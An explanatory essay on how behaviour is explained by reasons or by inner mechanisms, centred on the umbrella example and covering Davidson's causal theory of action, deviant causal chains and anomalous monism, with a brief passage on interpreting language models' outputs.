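# Explaining Behaviour by Reasons or by Inner Mechanisms

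## Two ways to explain what someone does

People explain what others do in at least two ways. They give the reasons a person had, or they cite a rule or mechanism that connects the person's behaviour with states inside her. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about how these kinds of explanation are related, and about what each justifies saying about someone's beliefs and desires.

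A woman picks up an umbrella as she leaves home. One explanation is that she believes it will rain, wants to stay dry, and thinks an umbrella will keep the rain off, which makes taking it sensible. The other kind starts from what an observer can record. People who carry umbrellas usually expect rain, so this woman probably does too. A physiologist with good enough instruments might also trace how the sight of dark clouds leads, through activity in her eyes, brain and muscles, to her hand closing on the handle.

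### Attitudes and reasons

Believing that it will rain and wanting to stay dry are propositional attitudes. These are states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, that have a proposition as their object. A proposition is what a "that" clause expresses, for example that it will rain. Philosophers disagree about what these states are, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, but most accept that they exist and that people constantly rely on them to explain and predict one another's behaviour. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, we infer that he now believes she will be there and expect him to act accordingly.

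A reasons explanation shows that an action was sensible given what the agent believed and wanted. Philosophers also call it a rationalisation, which in this literature does not imply bad faith. In an essay first published in 1963 and collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) traced every such explanation to a pair of states. The agent has a favourable attitude (a "pro attitude") towards actions with a certain feature, and she believes that this action has that feature. The woman wants to do what will keep her dry, and she believes that taking the umbrella will. Speakers usually mention only half of the pair, as in "She thinks it's going to rain", because the other half is obvious.

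The pair explains an action under some descriptions and not under others. Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. These are all descriptions of one action. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but he had no reason for alerting the prowler. Similarly, if the woman took the last umbrella in the house, her wish to stay dry explains why she took an umbrella but is not a reason for leaving her husband without one.

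The standard of good sense here is low. Davidson remarked that a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it worth doing, even when he gives in. The yen still explains the drinking, because from the man's point of view there was "something to be said for the action". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. If the woman had read the forecast for the wrong city, nothing about the weather favoured taking an umbrella, but her reason for taking it is still clear.

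### Rules and mechanisms

An outer-to-inner mapping is a general rule that assigns a particular inner state to something observable, such as a piece of behaviour, a facial expression or a stimulus. One example is "People who take umbrellas when they leave home believe that it will rain." A mechanism consists of parts, here receptors, nerve cells and muscles, that together produce the movement. An observer can know the rule without knowing anything about the mechanism.

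We use the umbrella rule to infer what someone believes from what she does. A more familiar generalisation predicts behaviour from attitudes: if someone wants something and believes that a certain act is the most efficient way to get it, she will try to perform that act. This generalisation could be true even if the umbrella rule were false. Even if everyone who expected rain and wanted to stay dry took an umbrella, some people might carry one every day from habit.

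Both generalisations have exceptions, and philosophers distinguish two sorts of law. A strict law has no exceptions. Rupert (2008), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws, Component Forces, and the Nature of Special-Science Properties*, assigns strict laws to fundamental physics, including any irreducibly probabilistic laws whose probabilities never vary. A hedged law holds only when other things are equal, or *ceteris paribus*, as most of the literature puts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* gives as examples Mendel's laws of inheritance and the economic law that rising demand raises the price in a perfectly competitive market with constant supply.

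If psychology has laws, they seem to be hedged, meaning that they hold only when other things are equal. The exceptions in *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* closely fit the woman with the umbrella. She will not try to take it if she believes that doing so has consequences she hates more than getting wet, if she believes that she cannot, if something distracts her, or if she has a sudden brain haemorrhage. Nobody can say exactly where the list ends. The hedge covers the unlisted exceptions, which makes a hedged law hard to refute. If someone points to a woman who expected rain and left her umbrella behind, a defender of the law can reply that other things were not equal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson denied that any strict laws connect mental states with physical states or with one another. That denial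 does not rule out hedged laws.

### Norms and frequencies

An investigator tests the umbrella rule by counting. If ninety of a hundred people who leave home with umbrellas expect rain, the rule is right nine times in ten among people like these, and it would be just as reliable if nobody could explain the connection. If ninety of a hundred people who scratched their left ear also expected rain, ear-scratching would be as good a sign of that belief as carrying an umbrella, even though expecting rain gives nobody a reason to scratch an ear.

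We judge a reasons explanation by whether the action makes sense given the person's attitudes, and how often people act that way doesn't settle this. If a woman takes an umbrella on a cloudless day because she borrowed it from a neighbour and wants to return it, her action is unusual but makes complete sense. If someone told us instead that she took it because she believed the day would be dry and wanted to travel light, we would say that this explains nothing yet, and wait for a further belief or desire that made sense of the action.

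In practice, each method depends on the other. The woman might be taking an umbrella because she expects rain, owes it to a neighbour or needs it for a part in a play. An observer who knows nothing else about her does well to guess the most common reason, which is a matter of counting. An investigator who counts must first find out which of the hundred people expect rain. She usually does this by asking them, and she then has to interpret their answers, which involves treating them as speakers who generally have reasons for what they say.

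The contrast has a longer history in the theory of the social sciences. In 1894 the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey distinguished explaining, which he thought uses only the intellect, from understanding, which draws on all the powers of the mind together. Natural scientists look for causal laws, while historians and other students of human life mainly try to understand what people's actions mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) notes that he still thought causal laws of economic growth or scientific progress possible, and ruled out only overarching laws of history. The sociologist Max Weber (1994), in *Definition of Sociology*, a text that goes back to 1921, asked for both understanding and causal explanation. We can see that a man is chopping wood, but to understand why, we need his motive. He may be earning a wage, laying in firewood, amusing himself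 or working off a fit of rage. Weber warned that however well one of these fits, it remains a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until experience confirms it. He therefore set two tests for an interpretation. It is adequate "on the level of meaning" if its parts fit together by our usual habits of thought, and causally adequate if past experience makes it probable that events will take the same course again. In his example of arithmetic, our norms of calculation fix the correct answer to a sum, but only statistics can show how likely people are to get it right and which mistakes they typically make. Weber considered a regularity that passes only the causal test incomprehensible, however exact the figures.

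Psychologists still disagree about this. In *Against the reduction of teleology to sophisticated causal explanation*, Gaj (2021) argues that psychology needs explanations by reasons, and that Arocha, who also criticises causal explanation, ends up endorsing it by accident.

### Four commitments that come apart

Reductionism here means the view that the best or only real explanation of behaviour is how the brain's parts work. The word has had many other senses. Weiskopf (2020), in *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience*, describes a century in which people championed reductionism, declared it dead, revived it and reformed it. He observes that local reductionist projects flourish even though the ideal of one unified science has lost its appeal.

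The view is attractive because, as Bennett noted in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, chemical explanations involve wider and deeper principles and in theory allow more precision. He asked why we should not always prefer them to explanations by thoughts and wants, and granted that each fact, taken separately, has a deeper explanation of this kind. The reductionist's difficulty begins when we take the facts together. The woman might have telephoned for a taxi, borrowed a raincoat or stayed indoors. As bodily movements these have very little in common, but her expecting rain and wishing to stay dry would make sense of any of them.

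Disputes about reduction often run together four commitments:

- Laws, strict or hedged, link behaviour to inner states.
- Mechanisms explain behaviour.
- The lower level, that of nerve cells and molecules, explains behaviour best.
- Researchers should study behaviour before they study the brain.

Someone can believe in laws without having a view about mechanisms, as the umbrella seller shows. Mechanisms do not guarantee laws either. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, point out that different brain circuits, or different configurations of one circuit, may produce the same behaviour, and that the same circuit may produce different behaviours. If umbrella-taking is like this, a physiologist could explain every case by its mechanism and still have no rule for inferring one particular brain state from the movement.

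One can also accept that mechanisms explain behaviour but deny that the lower level explains it best. Krakauer and colleagues, for example, argue that interventions on neurons test what causes what, while careful analysis of behaviour provides understanding. Marshall, a psychologist, writes in *Relating Psychology and Neuroscience* that cognitive neuroscience, which combines information-processing accounts of the mind with the study of the brain, does not necessarily support reductionism. In *A Reconciliation for the Future of Psychiatry*, Hutto (2016) describes a similar compromise in the work of the philosopher George Graham. Graham holds that rationality is part of what makes a state mental, but he appeals to neural mechanisms to explain why unwilling addicts relapse. On his account, these mechanisms "gum up" the workings of reason from outside.

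The commitments do depend on each other in one respect, since anyone who thinks the lower level explains behaviour best must also think that it explains behaviour. Yet the most radical reductionists have no use for laws that link behaviour to beliefs. Marshall mentions philosophers who expect descriptions of neurobiological processes to eventually replace psychological constructs such as belief, which would leave those laws with nothing to describe.

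People with very different theories can agree to study behaviour first, because this is a rule about the order of work. Krakauer and colleagues recommend it because neural data alone rarely reveal what process the neurons are carrying out. Krakauer was still defending this order in a 2026 podcast interview with Rutt, *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. A reductionist could accept the order and still hold that neurons supply the real explanation. Behaviourists went further and kept to behaviour alone. B. F. Skinner studied how food makes a hungry rat more likely to press a lever when a light is on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, analytical behaviourists made a claim about meaning, that to attribute a belief to someone is to describe how she tends to behave in particular situations. On that view, there is no hidden state behind her behaviour to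 discover.

Critics use the label "reductionist dogma", as well as milder phrases. Krakauer and colleagues write of a "reductionist bias". *Psychology and Neuroscience*, a paper in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes a "naively reductionist view" as prevalent in psychology, medicine and neuroscience. Hutto uses the word "neurocentric" and criticises the assurance that everyone knows psychological phenomena have their roots in brain processes. These critics object to an assumption that, they think, nobody has properly argued for. Their charge applies to people who hold that the lower level explains behaviour best, but not to neuroscientists who hold only that mechanisms explain it. The label is not evidence of how many researchers hold the stronger view.

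### Opaque machines

The choice between the two kinds of explanation matters in practice for machines whose workings are hard to follow, above all language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Someone who asks a language model whether to take an umbrella may get good advice and a good reason for it. She can explain the reply by saying that the model has a belief about the weather and aims to be helpful, and this explanation may fit everything the model goes on to write. Even so, the network may have no internal state that corresponds to that belief. To find out, she would need a way to infer the model's states from its output or internal activity, and she would have to check that method against cases where the state is already known. With people, much of that knowledge comes from asking them. A language model's answers about itself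 are weaker evidence, because it has learned from human writing how people talk about their beliefs.

Explaining how a system works can be difficult even with access to its parts. Krakauer and colleagues cite an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied many neuroscience techniques to a single microprocessor as it ran three classic video games. The processor's operations were already known, and an engineer could draw them as a flow chart, but the techniques could not explain how it worked.

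## Whether an agent's reasons cause its actions

When we say that a woman took an umbrella because she expected rain, we might mean only that expecting rain made this a sensible thing to do. We might also mean that the expectation caused her to take it. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and a 1963 essay by Davidson did most to overturn that consensus. The dispute was partly about whether explaining an action requires a general law.

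### Laws about rational agents

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, thought that explanations of events all have the same form. We explain an event when we can derive the statement that it happened, with certainty or high probability, from a general law and a description of the circumstances. He applied this to reasons explanations as well. On the model that Patten attributes to him, an explanation of the umbrella would run as follows:

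1. The woman was leaving home, expected rain and wanted to stay dry.
2. She was a rational agent at the time.
3. In that situation, any rational agent will take an umbrella.
4. Therefore, she took an umbrella.

The second line is an ordinary factual claim that could be false, since she might have been drunk or panicking. Hempel intended the third line as an empirical law. *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) gives a weaker version, in which a rational agent will probably act this way.

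Hempel used this law in place of a norm from an earlier account by William Dray, a philosopher of history. Dray thought that to understand why someone did something is to see that the action was appropriate in her situation. On his account, an explanation of the umbrella relies on what he called a principle of action, in this case that the thing to do in a situation like this is to take an umbrella. The explanation needs no line about rationality and no empirical law. The principle would still hold even if half the town went out without umbrellas.

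Hempel objected that for this reason the principle cannot explain what the woman did. People often fail to do the sensible thing, so the fact that taking an umbrella was sensible does not establish that she took one. We have to add that she was disposed to act on the principle, which is a description of her rather than a norm.

Hempel's law also has problems. *Explaining the Explainers* gives the example of Thomas Becket, who changed his whole way of life when he became archbishop. We can understand the change if we know what Becket thought his new office required of him. It is much harder to believe that every rational agent would have done the same, because people can revise or reject the policies they live by, and sometimes do improbable things. Hempel could describe the situation in more detail, including Becket's particular convictions, until nobody else fitted the description. But then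 the only evidence for the law would be the case it was supposed to explain.

### Dispositions and the question "Why?"

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that beliefs and motives are hidden events that cause behaviour. He argued that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel accordingly in a great many situations. A woman who expects rain, for example, will tend to bring in the washing, worry about tomorrow's picnic and agree when a neighbour says the clouds look bad. *Beliefs as inner causes* (Curry, 2018) defends Ryle's view.

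Ryle thought that motives explain actions in the way that brittleness explains why a pane of glass breaks when a stone hits it. The impact is an event that causes the breaking. Brittleness is the tendency of the glass to shatter when something strikes it, not a second event alongside the impact. Similarly, if a man boasted from vanity, then boasting is the sort of thing he would do when he has a chance to be admired. Critics replied that a man might boast from vanity only once in his life. Davidson added that even this man wants people's admiration and believes that boasting will win it, so Ryle's analysis relies on the belief and desire that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

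In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein, argued that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If a woman is asked why she left her husband without an umbrella and says she had no idea she had taken the last one, she rejects the question, and she did not leave him without one intentionally. If she answers "No particular reason", she accepts it. Repeating the question often brings out a wider description of the same action. She is reaching up to the shelf to get the umbrella, and she is getting the umbrella to keep dry. Anscombe also distinguished reasons from mental causes. If a man knocks over a cup because a face at the window startled him, he can say what caused it, but seeing the face gave him no reason to knock anything over.

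Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein had a further argument against treating reasons as causes. They thought causal claims rest on laws and on induction from past cases, whereas people usually know why they are doing something without relying on either.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson agreed with these philosophers that a reason fits an action into a familiar pattern and shows us what the agent saw in the action. But he thought they had not explained the word "because".

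He called the pair of attitudes behind an action, the pro attitude and the matching belief, its primary reason. Suppose the woman has two such pairs. She expects rain and wants to stay dry. The umbrella also belongs to a neighbour she will pass on the way, and she wants to return it. Either pair makes it sensible to take the umbrella, but she may have taken it only because of the rain. So a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason.

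Both pairs make the action reasonable, so reasonableness cannot distinguish the one she acted on. We could stipulate that a reason justifies an action only if the agent acted because of it, but that would use "because" to explain "because". Davidson concluded that the primary reason for an action is its cause. We already understand how naming a cause explains an event, and he thought no one had given another satisfactory account of the connection between reasons and actions. Stuart Hampshire, who opposed the causal view, had written that philosophers ought to find this connection mysterious.

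This argument relies on a lack of alternatives, so a rival can answer it by explaining, without mentioning causes, what makes a reason the one the agent acted on. A. I. Melden had tried to explain actions by their context. Suppose a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and he raises his arm. Melden suggested that raising his arm in that context is signalling, and that once we see this we understand what he did. Davidson replied that the context shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm. He might have raised it to stretch a stiff shoulder.

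Davidson also answered several objections to the idea that reasons could be causes at all:

- Beliefs and desires are states, and some philosophers thought that only events can be causes. Davidson pointed out that we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. In most cases there is also a suitable event nearby, such as the moment when the driver notices his turn coming up.
- Melden held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on the light seems logically tied to turning it on. Davidson replied that whether two events are logically connected depends on how we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, yet something did cause the fire.
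- Melden also feared that if actions had causes, the agent would be a helpless victim of what went on inside him. Davidson saw no reason to accept this. Some causes are simply states of the agent, and when those states are also his reasons, what they cause is a free and intentional action.

### Causes without laws about reasons

The hardest objection to the view that reasons are causes came from Hume's claim that one event causes another only if events like the first are always followed by events like the second. When we say that a man handed over his wallet because a robber threatened him, we don't imply that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré therefore concluded that reasons are not ordinary causes. Others tried to save the causal view by refining our rough generalisations to distinguish between kinds of threat and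 kinds of people.

Davidson thought this refinement was hopeless. When we look back on an action, we pick out one consideration as the reason for it, but at the time the agent was weighing it against others. To predict what she will do, we would need a way to measure how strongly each of her beliefs and desires counts with her, and adding detail to a generalisation about a single desire cannot provide one.

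Davidson argued that the causal view does not need laws linking reasons to actions. Hume's claim could mean that whenever A causes B, there is a law that uses the same words we used to describe A and B, or only that some law covers the two events under some description. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. It would be absurd to look for a law about events reported on those pages. Davidson thought it only slightly less absurd to look for one about hurricanes and catastrophes, because the laws needed to predict the damage precisely would use other concepts. Similarly, we can see a rock break a window and be certain of the cause without knowing which blows will break which windows.

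Davidson held that if a woman's expectation of rain caused her to take her umbrella, then some law covers the two events, but that law may describe them in the terms of neurology, chemistry or physics. He could therefore agree with Hempel that reasons are causes and with Dray that explaining an action does not require a law about rational agents. He later argued that no strict laws connect mental and physical states. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted on faith the principle that every cause needs a strict law behind it.

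This also helps answer the objection about self-knowledge. People usually know their reasons without evidence, but those reasons can still be causes, because we can know a cause without knowing a law. The causal view also explains how people can be wrong about their reasons, a possibility that psychologists have since studied in experiments. Davidson imagined someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely believe that he acted out of mercy when the other motive caused him to act.

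Davidson also used the idea that reasons are causes to explain weakness of will, which is acting intentionally against one's own better judgement. He held that the best reasons need not have the strongest effects. A smoker may judge that she has most reason to stay at her desk, while her desire for a cigarette has more power to move her. This is harder to describe if reasons only justify actions, because the smoker herself judges that staying was better justified.

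### The climber

Ten years after his first essay on the subject, Davidson described a case that his own theory could not handle. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire make sense of his letting go and also cause it, but he does not choose to let go or do so intentionally.

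The causal chain can also go wrong outside the agent's body. Davidson borrowed an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that an effect is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent reasoned that it would. This might rule out the gunman's case, since he expected the bullet to kill the victim. It does not help with the climber, because there the chain goes wrong between his thoughts and his hand. Davidson considered adding that the belief and desire must first make the climber want to loosen his hold. But that want could also unnerve him, and we would still have to say how it must cause the loosening. In 1963 Davidson had hoped to state sufficient conditions for intentional action, but he now despaired of spelling out the right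 way for attitudes to cause an action.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Brewer assumes that a reasons explanation requires the attitudes both to cause the action and to make it reasonable, and concludes that acting for a reason must involve something more. *On deviant causal chains* argues that we don't need a general criterion for telling deviant cases from normal ones. This is plausible for everyday practice, since we can usually find out whether the climber decided to let go. It is less helpful for defining intentional action in terms of causes.

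Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, agrees that reasons must be causes but thinks Davidson looked for the fault in the wrong place. The phrase "in the right way" suggests that the link between these two mental states and the movement of the hand is peculiar. On Stueber's view, a belief and a desire count as someone's reasons only because of how they fit with the rest of what she thinks and wants, so we would not find the difference by examining the link alone. He thinks we recognise it through empathy, by re-enacting the other person's thinking and seeing how the considerations would have counted in favour of the action.

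The climber example shows that a cause can make an action reasonable without being the reason for it. This does not refute Davidson's 1963 claim that the reason for an action is its cause, but it weakens his argument. Davidson had challenged his opponents to explain "because" without mentioning causes, yet his own explanation works only for causes that operate in the right way. If "the right way" just means "as a reason", he has not fully explained "because" either. According to Stueber, non-causal views have revived because this problem has persisted.

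The philosopher Carl Ginet holds that the agent's intention settles which reason she acts on. If the woman takes the umbrella intending to keep dry by doing so, she takes it because of the rain, whatever caused her arm to move. The climber is no difficulty for Ginet, since he had no such intention. A defender of the causal view will ask what makes this the intention she is acting with, if it need not help produce the movement.

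### What people mean by "because"

Even if reasons are causes, people may not have causes in mind when they talk about reasons. Curry argues that many philosophers and psychologists, citing Davidson, have assumed that when ordinary people explain an action by a belief, they regard the belief as part of a mental mechanism that produced the action. He calls this assumption "Davidson's dogma".

Curry admits that Davidson's own view was subtler. Davidson thought that beliefs are dispositions, and that explaining an action by a belief only points towards some event, such as noticing the clouds, that triggered the action. Curtis (2016) attacks the same tradition more broadly in *A Therapeutic Elimination of “Belief” and “Desire” from Causal Accounts of Action*. He denies that philosophers are entitled to assume that "belief" and "desire" pick out the causes of action. If they did, he reasons, we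 would expect to find them in cognitive psychologists' causal models. He also examines how people use these words outside philosophy, for instance when they make excuses or say "I believe that" to sound less certain.

Curry's case rests on a distinction between two kinds of cause. An action depends on a belief if the agent would not have acted without it. A belief produces an action if it is part of the process that generates the action. Ryle could accept that actions depend on beliefs, and Curry thinks most explanations require only this. He imagines Patrick, a graduate student who fetches a meal-replacement drink from the fridge. Patrick believes that the drink is filling and that it is delicious, but today he fetches it because it is filling. Davidson would say that only the first belief led to the action. Curry replies that we have not yet described the action fully. Patrick went to the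 fridge hungrily, and going greedily would have been a different action, even if it looked the same on film. Once we describe the action richly enough, it fits only one of the beliefs.

However, something must make it true that Patrick went hungrily when he was disposed to go for either reason. The obvious test is to ask what he would have done if he had not been hungry, but it can fail. Suppose that the woman took her umbrella because she expected rain, but that under a clear sky she would have remembered her neighbour and taken it to return it. She would then have taken it even if she had not expected rain. Curry could say that taking it to return it would have been a different action. But to tell these two actions apart, we already need to know which reason she acted on.

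Curry also draws on psychological research. Bertram Malle found that the more intentional people think behaviour is, the more likely they are to explain it by the agent's reasons. Henry Wellman's group found that preschool children gave psychological explanations for nearly all intended actions and physical ones for movements with physical causes. These results show that people treat reasons differently from other causes, which Davidson never denied. Malle himself thinks people see reasons as bringing about the decision to act.

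Experiments by Tania Lombrozo bear more directly on the question. When participants explained accidental behaviour, they considered both dependence and production in judging causes, but when they explained intentional behaviour, only dependence seemed to matter. If an outcome depended on two people's intentional actions, participants rated both people as causes to a similar degree, even though a physical process connected only one of them to the outcome. But these ratings concern how a person's action is related to its outcome, so they do not show whether people think that a belief produces the action. Curry accepts that the dogma may still be true, but he claims that nobody has produced evidence for it. He says he knows of no experiment on how people attribute beliefs that was designed to test it.

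### Whether the reasoning must be good

Several philosophers, including Davidson, have held a weaker form of Dray's idea that we explain an action by showing it to be appropriate. They hold that we can explain someone's behaviour by her attitudes only if we present her as largely rational. Some of them have inferred that the social sciences need a different kind of explanation from physics. Grüne-Yanoff (2008) rejects both claims in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*. In his view, an explanation has to make the agent's reasoning intelligible, and bad reasoning can be perfectly intelligible.

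In a well-known experiment, subjects saw four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, and chose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Most chose only the A. They should also have chosen the 3, because an A on its back would break the rule. We can explain their choice by supposing that they reason from "this is an A" to "the number must be even", but never from "the number is odd" to "this cannot be an A". A second example is a wishful thinker who believes that rain would ruin his wedding and so insists, while standing in the rain, that it is dry. A third comes from southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where the share of mothers who never breastfed differed by as much as 30 per cent between neighbouring regions. More infants died where fewer mothers breastfed, yet most of the mothers seem to have just copied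 the women around them.

These cases are evidence against the view that explicable reasoning must be good reasoning. They are a weaker objection to Davidson's 1963 claim, which was only that a reason justifies an action in an "anaemic" sense. The subjects wanted to test the rule and thought that turning over the A would test it. A mother who wanted to do as her neighbours did also had, from her own point of view, something to be said for what she did. The wishful thinker is a more serious problem, because his dread of rain does not count in favour of the belief that it is dry. Davidson might reply that the dread is a mental cause of the belief but not a reason for it, like the thought that loosened the climber's grip. That would save the principle, but he would be conceding that attitudes can explain a belief without making it reasonable.

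Another argument for the normative view is that someone acts for a reason only if she thinks it counts in favour of what she does. Grüne-Yanoff gives two answers. First, people often act on motives they are unaware of, like a man whose table manners express a wish to seem sophisticated, although he would never defend them that way. Second, if an agent does think she has a good reason, that is a fact about her, which we can report without agreeing with her. Hempel made much the same point against Dray.

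Grüne-Yanoff requires a general rule of inference, instead of rationality, to lead from the agent's attitudes to her intention. The rule must not be so permissive that we could derive any intention from it, because it would then explain nothing. This requirement applies to whoever constructs the explanation, and he thinks it is the same kind of requirement we place on theories in natural science. The requirement may be too weak. "Anyone who expects rain forms the intention to scratch her left ear" is a general rule that starts from an attitude and allows only one conclusion, but even if it were true of someone, we would still want to know why she scratched her ear.

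## The argument that no strict laws connect mental and physical states

In 1963 Davidson thought that if a woman's expectation of rain caused her to take her umbrella, some law had to cover the two events, though perhaps in the terms of neurology or physics. In *Mental Events* (1970), he argued that no strict law could cover them in terms of beliefs and desires. He concluded from this that any mental event with physical causes or effects must itself be a physical event. He called this position anomalous monism. It is a monism because it treats all events as physical, and it is anomalous because mental events, described as mental, do not fall under strict laws.

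### Three principles that seem to conflict

Davidson began with three principles:

- According to the interaction principle, at least some mental events cause physical events or have physical causes. If someone sank the battleship *Bismarck*, for example, his perceptions, calculations and decisions helped to cause the sinking.
- According to the cause-law principle, a strict law covers any two events that are cause and effect.
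- According to the anomalism principle, there are no strict laws by which we could predict or explain mental events.

These principles look contradictory. When the woman notices dark clouds, the clouds cause a mental event, which helps to move her arm. The cause-law principle requires a strict law that covers the noticing and the movement, but the anomalism principle seems to rule out such a law.

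Davidson resolved the conflict with the distinction between events and their descriptions that he had used in 1963. A strict law can cover the woman's noticing the clouds if that event also has a physical description, perhaps as activity in her brain.

This gave him an argument that mental events are physical:

1. A mental event, *m*, causes a physical event, *p*.
2. A strict law therefore covers *m* and *p* under some description of each.
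3. No strict law uses mental descriptions, so this law uses physical ones.
4. So *m* has a physical description, which is all that Davidson required of a physical event.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that step 3 needs a further assumption, because a law that isn't mental might belong to chemistry or biology rather than physics. Davidson assumed that only physics could provide a closed system of strict laws, but he never gave a conclusive reason for this.

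Earlier identity theorists mostly thought that we could identify mental events with physical events only by discovering correlations between kinds of events. If every pain went with a certain brain process, that would be a reason to think that pain is that process. Philosophers call an identity between kinds type identity. Davidson argued only for token identity, which means that each individual mental event is some physical event. The woman's noticing the clouds today and her noticing them last week might be quite different kinds of event in her brain. On this view, someone who knew the whole physical history of the world might still be unable to predict a single mental event described in mental terms. Davidson later developed this point with a story about an artificial man whose makers know his physical construction completely.

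Interaction is the hardest premise to deny, although Davidson's 1963 essay did not prove it. He argued there that reasons cause actions, and a dualist can accept this while denying that actions are physical events. The cause-law principle is more doubtful. Davidson assumed it in 1970 and later defended it by arguing that, without laws, we can't distinguish real changes in objects from changes of description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that hedged laws, which hold only when other things are equal, would be enough for that. Anscombe and others rejected the principle because we can be sure that striking a match lit it while knowing that many struck matches don't light. Davidson's answer from 1963 was that the law may use a different description of the events. This makes the principle compatible with the example but gives us no reason to believe the principle.

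Quantum mechanics need not undermine the cause-law principle, because a probabilistic law can be strict if it includes everything that could affect the outcome. When the outcome fails to occur, no omitted factor explains why. If the cause-law principle is false for some other reason, the argument for identity fails, but the anomalism principle, which Davidson supported separately, could still be true.

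### Writing a law about umbrellas

He began with the failure of behaviourist definitions. Suppose we try to say, without using mental words, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. We might say that when someone else makes the sound "Is there life on Mars?", the man makes the sound "Yes". But this shows what he believes only if he understands English, means to answer, and takes the sound as a question. Each time we repair the definition, we add another mental condition.

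The same thing happens if we try to turn the umbrella rule into a strict law. We might start with "Anyone who reaches for an umbrella as she leaves home believes that it will rain" and deal with the exceptions as they come up:

- One woman is returning the umbrella to a neighbour. We add that the person must want to keep dry, which is a desire.
- Another wants to keep dry, but the threat is a leaking roof at the station. We add that she must believe nothing except rain is likely to wet her.
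- A third thinks rain unlikely, but hates getting wet so much that she carries an umbrella on a one-in-ten chance. We now have to specify how much she minds getting wet, and how she weighs that against the nuisance of carrying it.
- A fourth has mistaken the umbrella for her walking stick. We add that she must know what she is reaching for.

Even if we replaced these conditions with descriptions of behaviour, we would still have to know what each woman intended when she reached for the umbrella. Suppose that, instead of mentioning the first woman's wish to return the umbrella, we excluded anyone who later hands it to a neighbour. This rule would fail to exclude the first woman if she found the neighbour out and carried the umbrella home again. It would also wrongly exclude someone who took an umbrella because she expected rain and then gave it to a neighbour who had none.

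Repeated failures do not prove that every attempt will fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* notes that a reductionist could offer a longer definition and challenge us to find a counterexample. Davidson said that these considerations provided only hints. He allowed that some enormous list of physical descriptions might happen to fit all and only the people who believe that it will rain, but he claimed that we would have no reason to trust the list in the next case.

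To explain this, Davidson used a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain time and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue. This supports the generalisation that all emeralds are green, but it gives us no reason to expect the unexamined ones to be grue, since those would have to be blue. Davidson suggested that mental and physical terms are similarly unsuited to one another, but he immediately added that this mismatch only prevents us from treating a rule that connects them as more than roughly true. If people who took umbrellas in the past usually expected rain, that is often a good reason to think that the next person who takes one does too.

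### Which generalisations we can sharpen

Davidson distinguished two kinds of rough generalisation. We can improve a *homonomic* one by adding conditions in the same vocabulary. In *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, Keil quotes a law that a metal bar's length changes by a fixed proportion for each degree of temperature change. If someone is squeezing the bar in a vice, the law gives the wrong length. We can correct it by mentioning the force on the bar, which is another physical quantity.

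A *heteronomic* generalisation may give us reason to think that a precise law is at work, but we could state that law only in a different vocabulary. For example, "People who expect rain and want to keep dry take umbrellas" fails when someone faints in the hall. We can't describe this exception in terms of her other beliefs and desires, so we have to turn to physiology. Davidson supposed that most practical knowledge, and most science, is heteronomic.

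Davidson thought that we can sharpen a generalisation indefinitely only if its terms come from a closed and comprehensive theory. *Anomalous Monism*, an entry for *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind*, explains that a theory is closed if nothing outside its subject matter causes events within it, and comprehensive if its laws cover all those events. This is why "All men are mortal" is not a strict law in Davidson's sense, although it has no exceptions.

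Psychology is not closed, because physical causes such as bright lights, drugs and blows to the head affect what people think. So no strict law can mention only mental events. Davidson needed a further argument to rule out strict laws that connect the mental and the physical. One such law might mention mental and physical conditions together, such as expecting rain and not having a brain haemorrhage. Another might pair each belief with a brain state that occurs at the same moment.

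### The role of rationality

He introduced it by comparing beliefs with lengths. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If our measurements of three rods violated this rule, we might decide that our test was faulty or that the rods had changed shape. We could not easily give up the rule, because without it we could not rank things by length at all. Davidson called such principles constitutive, meaning that they are part of what makes something a length.

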